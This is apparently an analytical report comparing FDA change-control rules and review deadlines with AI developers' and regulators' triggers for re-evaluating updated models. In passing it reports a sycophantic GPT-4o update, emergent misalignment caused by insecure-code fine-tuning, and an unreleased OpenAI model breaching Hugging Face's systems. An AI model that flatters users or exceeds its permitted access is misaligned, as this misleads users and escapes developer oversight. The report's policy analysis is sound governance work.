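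The petition also assumed that radiologists would notice if the software got worse. The FDA replied that they often can't tell in time whether the software was right. When software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to check it. The same difficulty would weaken the rollback rule in the worked example, because that rule depends on someone confirming the missed cases.

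The FDA suggested that companies could achieve some of what the petition wanted through change control plans. Such a plan lets a company update its device faster because the FDA has already examined the particular changes and tests. Harrison.ai wanted faster updates based on an earlier clearance and a monitoring plan that the FDA said it would have had no way to evaluate. An AI developer would be making a similar request if it asked to skip re-evaluation solely because it had a good safety record.

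### Why a chatbot is harder

A change control plan works best when the software has a defined job and the company can measure its performance. Every X-ray in the worked example either shows a collapsed lung or doesn't. But people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, and for many of them nobody has agreed on a right answer or a pass mark.

If OpenAI had written a change control plan before its April 2025 update, the plan would probably have had no pass mark for sycophancy, and the update could have been released with a regulator's advance approval. Tests designed around the planned change would also have missed the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found.

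The FDA also requires that planned changes keep a device within its intended use. AI developers often update a model so that it can do new things, and under the FDA's standard many of those updates could not be included in a plan.

Some parts of an AI system are a better fit for advance approval, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The filter has one job, and evaluators can measure the share of harmful requests it blocks (sensitivity) and the share of harmless requests it allows (specificity). A developer could retrain it under a plan with hidden test prompts, separate checks for each language and a rollback rule. But unlike software that reads X-rays, the filter faces attackers who look for whatever it misses, so evaluators would have to keep adding new attacks to the test set. They would also need to retest the whole system if the developer changed the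 model behind the filter, because a more capable model makes each missed request more dangerous.

The FDA has not yet decided how to handle medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supported judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. That could help the FDA decide how much evidence to demand, but a company would still need a pass mark before it could write a plan.

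Approving changes in advance is also harder when customers change the model themselves. AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation* describes a petition about models that interpret both medical images and text. Mosaic argues that a model built and sold for diagnosis is a medical device even if the customer fine-tunes it before use. If the FDA agrees, the developer will be responsible for the model it sells. But the developer couldn't test the effects of a hospital's fine-tuning in advance, because it doesn't have the hospital's data.

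## Re-evaluation triggers already written for general-purpose AI models

Developers of general-purpose AI models wrote the first re-evaluation triggers in voluntary policies on catastrophic risk. Anthropic, which makes Claude, set the most precise one. Until February 2026, it promised a full assessment once a model's effective compute had quadrupled or six months of smaller improvements had built up. Anthropic has since replaced this with regular reports and a judgement about whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. OpenAI and Google also rely on judgement, and the laws that now apply to all three leave most of the decision to the developer.

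### Fourfold, or six months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required stronger safeguards for models that reached certain thresholds of dangerous ability. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment to check whether a model was still far enough below the thresholds, and aimed to finish it within about a month.

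It did not do this for every version. It first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed comprehensively. Either of two conditions was enough:

- On automated tests in risky subjects, the model had gained at least as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

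If neither was true, the policy required no further testing, although the employee in charge of the policy could order a full assessment anyway.

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer doubles the computation and also finds a method that gets twice as much from each operation, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic inferred effective compute from test results, so a model had four times the effective compute of an earlier one if it performed as well as the earlier one would have with four times the training computation. The company described the best way to measure this as an open research question. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked whether a model's effective compute had risen 3.9 times or 4.1 times, whereas a tablet maker and the FDA can both count the tablets in a batch and agree on whether it is more than ten times the size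 of the pilot batch.

The fourfold condition covered pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Models also improve through fine-tuning, better prompts and better scaffolding. Anthropic had no good way to convert those gains into effective compute, so it counted months instead. Counting months is crude, since six months of work might produce a breakthrough or almost nothing, but it doesn't require anyone to predict which improvements will matter.

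Both conditions used the last comprehensively assessed model as the baseline, so Anthropic could not have avoided an assessment by splitting one large improvement into several small ones.

The testers also tried to cover some changes in advance. They used a version of the model without its safety training and gave it the tools, expert prompts and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker might use. They left a safety margin in case a customer fine-tuned the model through Anthropic's service, or someone stole it, in the following months. If evaluators have measured what a model can do with good tools and no refusals, a later edit to the system prompt is unlikely to expose a dangerous ability they missed.

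This protects only the capability findings, not those about safeguards and behaviour. Even the capability findings become outdated, because people keep discovering better ways to use a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which calls for similar tests, therefore treats any one result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy set the interval at three months. The company extended it to six in October 2024, after finding that the shorter interval led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Anthropic (2026) recounts that its last round of evaluations under the old rule finished three days late, and that it thought the extra time had improved them. Some of its evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Without these, a model can look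 less capable than it is.

A trigger that requires re-evaluation too often can make the tests worse, though the evidence for this is Anthropic's explanation of its own missed deadline. Anthropic could have hired more evaluators, but it chose to halve the number of scheduled assessments.

### From a number to a judgement

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding its thresholds hard to apply. On 10 February it reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5, a trigger with a fixed baseline but no numerical margin.

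Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the fourfold rule. The difficulty with thresholds may be part of the reason. The old rule suited models comfortably below a threshold, because it indicated when one might have moved closer. Once a model is near or past the threshold, the developer has to assume the dangerous ability is there and ask whether its safeguards are good enough, and knowing that effective compute has risen fourfold does little to answer that question.

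Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not for every new release. Each report covers all the models it offers to the public, with their test results, their safeguards and an overall assessment of the risk. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has analysed. The policy gives no number for "significantly" in either case.

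The baseline is now the most capable model that Anthropic has publicly analysed, even if the analysis appeared only in a system card, the document that developers publish alongside a new model. Each analysis can therefore raise the baseline for the next one. A series of modest improvements might never trigger a separate analysis, but the regular report keeps them from going unexamined for long.

An ordinary update could still take about seven months to appear in a risk report. A report may describe the models in use up to 30 days before its publication. The seven-month delay would occur if Anthropic released the update the day after that cut-off and published the next report six months after the first. Some changes that drug companies leave to their annual reports take longer to appear, but the FDA reserves that route for changes with minimal potential for harm.

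Anthropic's policy also allows it to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. This amounts to arguing that the models are comparable, since test results from one version are then used to support conclusions about another. A drug company making the same argument must decide in advance which results would count as highly similar, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require this.

Unlike the old trigger, the new policy covers changes to safeguards. Weakening a filter would not have triggered the fourfold rule, because it doesn't raise a model's effective compute. Anthropic now promises to keep its safeguards as the latest report describes them, or to track and report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It also promises to try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

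*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. Anthropic also controls the rule, and it published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The May version changed the conditions for a separate analysis. The FDA, by contrast, has kept most of its limits for tablets unchanged since the 1990s. Some revision is sensible because AI changes faster than tablet-making, but outsiders can hardly learn how well a trigger works if the company rewrites it every few months.

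### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of ..." and whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. It sets no numerical trigger. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, any incremental update "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

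OpenAI can discover that an increase is unexpectedly large only by testing the update. Its automated tests can keep up with frequent releases, and it adds slower expert studies when it wants more evidence. But the framework requires these automated tests only for models it already covers. For other updates, OpenAI first needs some reason to suspect a large increase.

The framework also exempts models that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from one that was below its "High" capability level. These ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This is reasonable for the risks in question, because if the parent model can't help anyone build a weapon, a version that refuses less often probably can't either. But the exemption applies to fewer models as capabilities improve. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached "Critical", the level above High,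 for cybersecurity. A fine-tuned version of Astra with weaker refusals could do serious damage without being any more capable than the original.

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI issued this version on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Sycophancy doesn't bring a model closer to any threshold, so OpenAI had no reason under the framework to assess that update.

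A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said the older framework is still the foundation. The newer one sets a lower threshold for severe harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident) and adds harmful manipulation to the risks. However, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with manipulation, so a change like the one to GPT-4o might still be released without a test for manipulation.

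These rules may not last much longer. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI was rewriting its 2025 framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. An unreleased OpenAI model had also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

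On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier trigger, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Carpenter and Ezell had asked whether approval should come before a large training run. The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for that, because OpenAI had not released the model and a trigger tied to release would have come too late. OpenAI was still working on the details in September.

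Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a definite procedure. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
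2. Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

Google checks the first condition after each round of post-training, the training that follows pretraining, by comparing the new version with the last fully assessed one. It compares the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. For the second condition, it may run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It also sets alert thresholds below the critical ones to warn that a model might cross a critical threshold before the next full assessment.

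This is a sensible way to limit resource-intensive tests, because a simpler check decides whether the full assessment follows. But the first condition is that the model has gained ability. If post-training weakened a model's refusals and left its abilities unchanged, the model would not meet that condition, and Google would not have to assess it again. Giving a model a new tool without retraining it would not prompt the check either. Google tries to allow for this in the original assessment by testing the model with the kind of scaffolding and computing power that later products are likely to use.

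Google, like Anthropic, has tried numerical triggers and given them up. In the first version of its framework, which Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates to May 2024, the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The law presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on systemic risk, sets up two levels of re-evaluation.

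The lighter level consists of quick tests, often automated, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each company chooses its own trigger points but must describe and justify them. They can be based on time, training computation, stage of development, who has access to the model, computing power per answer, or affordances (what the model is able to act on). If the quick tests, monitoring or a serious incident suggest a problem, the company must look more closely or carry out a full assessment.

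In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The company must do a full assessment before the model first goes on the market, and again whenever the conditions in Measure 7.6, later in the code, apply. It does not have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

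The main condition in Measure 7.6 is that the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools, a new use or a serious incident could all provide such grounds. If the company changes the model deliberately, it has to finish the assessment before putting the changed version on the market. This rule is the nearest thing AI has to prior approval, but the company reaches its own conclusion and sends a report to the EU's AI Office without needing outside approval.

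Under the second condition, a company must update its report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed.

The last exemption is a form of comparability, in which the company compares the model with a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The exemption applies if the company finds no materially different way for the model to cause harm, the model scores no higher on relevant quick tests (apart from a negligible margin of error), and the company knows of no other difference likely to raise the risk. The code sets no minimum size for those tests, so a company could qualify using a small, noisy one.

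The exemption for a forthcoming model is safe only if the new model replaces the old one. The new model will get its own full assessment, but customers often keep using an older version for months.

Companies can also soften the code's wording when they turn it into their own policies. Companies that sign the code agree to run the lighter tests throughout a model's life, but OpenAI writes in its framework that it "may from time to time" run them, and that the trigger points "may include" the release of an updated model. The code calls for an updated report every six months unless an exemption applies, but OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" it. OpenAI may still do exactly what the code asks, but its framework does not commit it to doing so.

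Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach this threshold. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose updates remain subject to the code however little computation they use.

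A hypothetical example shows how high the threshold is. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so a customer who fine-tuned the whole model would cross the threshold at about 5 trillion. In Betley et al., fine-tuning on only 6,000 examples of insecure code produced emergent misalignment. If each example had 500 tokens, the dataset would total 3 million tokens, and the customer could train on it more than a million times before crossing the threshold.

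If a one-third limit were used to trigger safety testing, it would miss almost every fine-tune known to have damaged a model's behaviour. It may still be a fair way to decide who has become a developer in their own right and must complete the required paperwork.

In the United States, the main rule is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a model meets that description. Google, for example, uses its two conditions to decide whether it has made a "substantial modification". OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly for the Californian law, but it limits its main test for updating a report to models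 covered by the EU's law.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach. The version the legislature passed that June also covered distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model's answers, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability with a small share of the original computation, so a rule based only on training computation could fail to cover the distilled model.

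### Four quarterly updates

The form of a trigger strongly affects when a model is re-evaluated. Suppose a developer fully assesses a model and then releases an update every three months, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the previous version. The table separately applies three simple rules to this case.

| Update | Months since the original | Effective compute against the previous version | Effective compute against the original | Fourfold rule, previous version as baseline | Fourfold rule, last assessed version as baseline | Six-month rule |
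|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | No assessment | No assessment | No assessment |
| Second | 6 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | No assessment | No assessment | Full assessment |
| Third | 9 | 1.5 times | 3.38 times | No assessment | No assessment | No assessment |
| Fourth | 12 | 1.5 times | 5.06 times | No assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |

If the developer compares each update with the previous version, it never has to run another full assessment. After two years at this pace, its model would have about 26 times the effective compute of the only fully assessed version. If the developer instead uses the last assessed version as the baseline, the third update comes close to triggering an assessment at 3.38 times its effective compute, and the fourth triggers one at 5.06 times.

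The six-month rule triggers an assessment at the second update and, once the six-month period restarts, again at the fourth. Anthropic's old policy combined this rule with the fourfold one. Assessing the second update would make it the new baseline for both rules. The fourth update would then have only 2.25 times the effective compute of the last assessed version, so the fourfold rule would never trigger an assessment.

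The fourfold rule would trigger a re-evaluation before the six-month limit only if effective compute quadrupled in under six months, a rate of more than 16 times a year. Anthropic's example of ordinary progress is a year in which training computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple, increasing effective compute ninefold. At that rate, effective compute takes about seven and a half months to quadruple, so the six-month limit would still be reached first. The fourfold rule would matter mainly if a developer released a much larger model all at once or if progress sped up considerably.

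Dropping the fourfold rule for that reason would be a mistake. If AI research sped up until effective compute grew 81 times a year, as in Anthropic's illustration of progress at twice the ordinary rate, each quarterly update would have three times the effective compute of the last. A developer with only a six-month rule could then release a version with nine times the effective compute of its baseline before assessing it. A rule based on capability triggers assessments sooner when progress speeds up, and a fixed schedule also covers changes that the measure of capability misses.

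The rules now in force don't clearly establish whether these four updates would require re-evaluation. Anthropic would cover them in its regular reports and publish a separate analysis of any it judged significantly more capable. One reasonable person might consider an increase of 2.25 times significant, while another might require 5 times. Google would compare each update, after post-training, with the last version it had fully assessed, and could order a full assessment after any of them or none. Under the EU's code, the company would need to assess an update before release if the change undermined its case for accepting the risks. It would also face the six-month deadline unless it qualified for an exemption.

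An advantage of judgement is that a developer that sees a sudden jump in hacking ability at the first update can assess the model at once, even though effective compute has risen only 1.5 times. But the developer also decides when there is nothing to worry about, and it usually wants to release the update.

### Four changes under three sets of rules

All four updates in that example made the model more capable. Many changes to a released model don't, and the rules differ much more in how they treat those changes. No drug or device rule applies to a chatbot's system prompt, so the table extends the FDA's reasoning by analogy.

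| Change | Drug rules | Device rules | Developers' policies | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt to make a chatbot friendlier | A reportable change, unless the company can rule out an effect on quality | The company decides whether safety could be significantly affected, and records its reasons | Usually no new assessment | Full assessment only if the edit undermines the case for accepting the risks |
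| Retraining a filter to block a new attack | Depends on the potential for harm, whatever the purpose | Review before release, unless an approved plan covers the change | No full assessment if capabilities stay the same; Anthropic reports noteworthy changes later | The company checks that its safeguards still work |
| Letting the model run code | No close equivalent among manufacturing changes | New evidence, and possibly a new application if the use changes | OpenAI covers significant new features; Google tries to allow for tools in the original assessment | A possible trigger point for lighter tests, then a full assessment if needed |
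| Fine-tuning by a customer | The rules assume that the company holding the approval makes the change | Responsibility unsettled for general-purpose medical models | OpenAI reviews the decision to offer fine-tuning, but need not fully assess each customer's version | The customer takes on a developer's duties above one-third of the original computation |

The rules differ most on changes to the system prompt. Under the reasoning of the drug guideline Q12, the developer would probably have to report even a one-line edit, while a device maker could decide for itself whether to report it and record its reasons. Most AI triggers would not cover the edit, because it doesn't change the weights or the model's underlying abilities. Anthropic's old policy did count better prompting among the improvements that built up over six months, so an assessment would at least have followed eventually.

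OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's sycophancy by editing the system prompt late on a Sunday night. A rule requiring 30 days' notice for every edit would have prohibited that repair. Drug companies can strengthen a warning as soon as they notify the FDA, and a similar route for urgent prompt edits would let a developer act at once and test afterwards. That route would need limits, since a developer could describe almost any edit as a repair.

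The FDA starts with what a change might damage, whereas most triggers in AI developers' policies start with the model's capabilities, which retraining the filter doesn't increase. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. Anthropic used to require its managers to approve certain safeguards again at least once a year, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

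This difference hardly matters for a weak model, but safeguards are the main reason it is acceptable to release a model such as Astra. For such a model, a retrained filter that blocks one new attack but lets through two old ones could do more harm than a modest gain in ability. The developer could quickly check for this by running its collection of earlier attacks against the new filter, which takes far less work than a comprehensive assessment. None of the developers' policies makes that test an explicit condition of releasing a patch.

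The rules are most alike in how they treat the new tool. A device maker that gave its product a new use would need new evidence, and both OpenAI and the EU's code treat a major new feature or affordance as a possible reason to test again. The rules differ on whether the first assessment can cover the tool in advance. Google's approach works if its testers gave the model a tool at least as powerful as the one customers later get. A regulator could check this by asking which tools the testers used, which is much easier than deciding whether an update is "significant".

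When a customer fine-tunes a model, it is hard to find someone to test the result. OpenAI reviews its decision to offer fine-tuning, and Anthropic's old assessments left a safety margin for what customers might do. Both approaches rely on predicting the effects of changes that nobody has made yet, and Anthropic admitted that these effects are very difficult to estimate. A developer that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can do better by automatically testing each customer's version before switching it on. If the developer has published the weights, it never sees the changed model, and the EU's rules for model developers don't require a customer below the one-third threshold to test it either.

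## FDA review deadlines and the safety of drugs approved near them

When a trigger requires an updated AI model to be retested, someone has to decide how long the evaluators may keep it. The US government's June 2026 order gives them up to 30 days before a release, if the developer agrees. The FDA has reviewed new drugs under deadlines since 1992, and researchers still disagree about whether those deadlines lead it to approve some drugs too quickly.

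### How the review clock works

In the 1950s the FDA approved most new drugs within a few months, according to the Harvard Gazette. Reviews grew longer as the agency added checks after thalidomide and other disasters, and until 1992 it faced no penalty for slow reviews. Critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA would decide on applications within a set time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which significantly improve on existing treatments or treat a disease that has no satisfactory one, and 12 months for other new drugs. Congress cut the 12-month deadline to 10 months in 1997, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts.

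The FDA meets its goal if it decides on 90% of applications in time. A rejection counts as much as an approval, and the company can usually answer the objections and apply again. No law forces the agency to meet the deadline, but *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that missing the goal in the programme's early years could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff. Once a drug is overdue, it can no longer count towards the goal, so the FDA has less reason to hurry.

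Reviews took an average of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The later average is well above 10 months, probably because a drug that fails its first review has to go through another. The deadlines don't fully explain the fall, because the FDA's drug centre also grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005 and gave more drugs the shorter deadline. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the average number of priority approvals had more than doubled since 1992.

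### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote with Ezell about an FDA for AI, studied the deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the data, and the researchers published a correction. Carpenter studied the question again in 2012 with different co-authors and data from a longer period.

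The 2012 paper first examines when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. After the six-month deadline took effect, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chances had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, approvals bunched in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth month after Congress changed it to 10. That shift is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

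Bunching is harmless if reviewers merely finish the same work on time. Carpenter and colleagues checked whether quality suffered by comparing drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. They used 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. For safety alerts, which they could count only from 1996, they used 247 drugs. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

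| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling one form of the drug, such as a tablet | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

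The interval for withdrawals is very wide because withdrawals are rare. If 2% of other drugs were eventually withdrawn, the figure for near-deadline drugs could be anywhere from 3% to 39%. The paper is much better evidence that a difference exists than of how large it is.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about having too little time for this, and the inspectors described a "rush to finalize drug labels". The FDA also consulted its advisory committees on a smaller share of drugs once it had deadlines. It may have consulted them least often on drugs approved near a deadline, but only one of the paper's two statistical models showed a significant difference.

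If this explanation is right, a deadline could harm patients even if it never caused the FDA to approve a bad drug. A hastily written label can leave doctors unaware of which patients a useful drug might hurt. An AI evaluation has a similar last stage, in which testers interpret odd results and write up the limits of what they tested. OpenAI's testers had noticed that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o "felt" off, and spending a few more days investigating that impression might have been more useful than running another benchmark.

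### Did the deadline cause the problems?

All of these studies are observational, so the drugs approved near a deadline may have differed from the others before the FDA began its review.

An invented example shows how this could mislead researchers. Suppose 100 new drugs are easy to judge and 100 are hard, and that 5% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones will have a serious problem regardless of when the FDA approves them. The FDA approves 80 of the easy drugs and 20 of the hard ones early, and the rest just before the deadline. Of the 100 early approvals, 8 will have problems, compared with 17 of the 100 late ones. Drugs approved near the deadline would look about twice as dangerous, even though the deadline had no effect on their safety.

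Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that drugs approved near the deadline were simply harder to judge. They controlled for the disease, the year, whether the drug had priority, how many similar drugs already existed and how many approvals the company had won before. They also matched near-deadline drugs with similar ones approved at other times. These methods don't capture a reviewer's private doubts about a particular drug. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, and many of those were presumably hard to judge too, so difficulty alone doesn't obviously explain the whole difference.

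In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the 2012 result. They report that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables. After they cleaned the data and added plausible confounders, the link between time constraints and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was among the FDA officials who had challenged the 2008 study. The FDA has an interest in defending its reviews, but it also knows best when it approved each drug, so its corrections deserve some weight.

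A different team, Nicholas Downing and colleagues, found the association again in a 2017 *JAMA* paper. They followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32% of the drugs had at least one safety event after approval, and that the rate was significantly higher among those approved near a deadline. It was also higher for biological drugs, psychiatric drugs and drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit.

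This is helpful but not fully independent confirmation, because many of the same drugs must appear in both studies. It also provides little evidence on the most alarming figure from 2012, because only three of the 123 events Downing's team counted were withdrawals. The rest were boxed warnings and other safety notices, which can also reflect wide use or good monitoring after approval. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of the research, describes the 2012 finding as suggesting a "potential link", which seems fair. The deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA decisions and may well have made some of them worse, but the size of the effect is unknown.

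### What patients gained from faster reviews

Delaying a drug that works also harms patients. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005; published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access under the 1992 law and its first renewal saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than about 56,000 life-years.

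The estimate of the loss is deliberately pessimistic. It attributes every safety withdrawal since 1992 to the law, even for drugs that a slower FDA would also have approved, and counts no benefit from the withdrawn drugs. Even so, the gain is more than three times the loss.

But the 56,000 covers only drugs that later came off the market. Most of the events in Downing's study involved drugs that stayed on sale, so the supposed upper limit leaves out any harm those drugs did before doctors received a warning. The gain is also an indirect estimate, because Philipson and colleagues converted the estimated economic value of earlier sales into life-years rather than counting patients who lived longer. In a later paper, Philipson and Sun valued the benefit at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

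These economists and Carpenter could all be right, because they studied different things. Philipson and colleagues judged the whole programme, including the extra reviewers, while Carpenter studied what happens in the last weeks before a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall. In 2008 Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that the researchers were "not arguing that these deadlines should be abandoned", but that other mechanisms might balance speed and rigour better.

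For AI, the balance depends on the update. Delaying a slightly better chatbot for a month does its users little harm, since they still have the old one, but delaying a patch for a safeguard that attackers have learned to evade could do much more.

### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, which would give companies a decision on selected drugs one to two months after the final submission, instead of the usual 10 to 12. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five priorities, such as treating an unmet need, lowering costs or moving production to the United States. The programme also covered supplements for manufacturing changes, according to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*.

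The FDA saved some of the time by letting companies submit parts of an application as they finished them, so reviewers had read much of it before the formal review period began. The review team then discussed its recommendation with a panel of senior officials, in a meeting modelled on those where hospital specialists discuss a cancer patient. The legal standard for approval stayed the same.

The first approval came on 9 December 2025, less than eight weeks after the first vouchers. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers by 12 November 2026. The approved drugs included a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy and the first gene therapy for inherited deafness. The programme brought approval forward by at least eight months for several of the drugs.

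Reviewers had doubts from the start, and some told the Associated Press that they had received little information about how the programme worked, according to PBS's *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*. Even senior officials were unsure who could legally approve these drugs, a decision career scientists normally make. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, argued in June 2026 that the schedule left too little time for a thorough review. He called it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (Eglovitch, 2026, in *DIA*).

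Other critics objected to how the FDA chose the drugs. *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) describes the selection process as opaque, even though Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, estimated that a voucher could be worth upwards of $100 million. McGovern describes concern that the FDA favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices. Opponents warned of politicised selection and of danger to patients from the short timeline in a letter published by the consumer group CSPI (2026). Drug companies also had complaints, and their trade groups wanted to know what would follow the pilot, according to *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

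The programme may already be over. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved it and had awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, but the health department says the pilot is continuing. Career scientists are again setting the timelines for the nine drugs still in it.

Nobody can yet tell whether these fast reviews missed anything. Downing's team needed more than a decade of follow-up, and the oldest of these approvals is a year old. A lack of scandals so far would be poor evidence that AI evaluators can safely work to the same schedule.

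### Thirty days for an AI model

Evaluators usually have access to an AI model for days or weeks before its release. Even the comprehensive assessments under Anthropic's old policy were meant to take about a month. The table compares these periods and what happens if the reviewer hasn't finished by the end.

| Review | Time allowed | If the reviewer hasn't finished |
|---|---|---|
| Standard new drug | 10 months | The drug stays off the market |
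| Priority new drug | 6 months | The drug stays off the market |
| Drug with a national priority voucher | 1 to 2 months (target) | The drug stays off the market |
| Moderate-risk change to an approved drug | 30 days' notice | The company may sell the changed drug |
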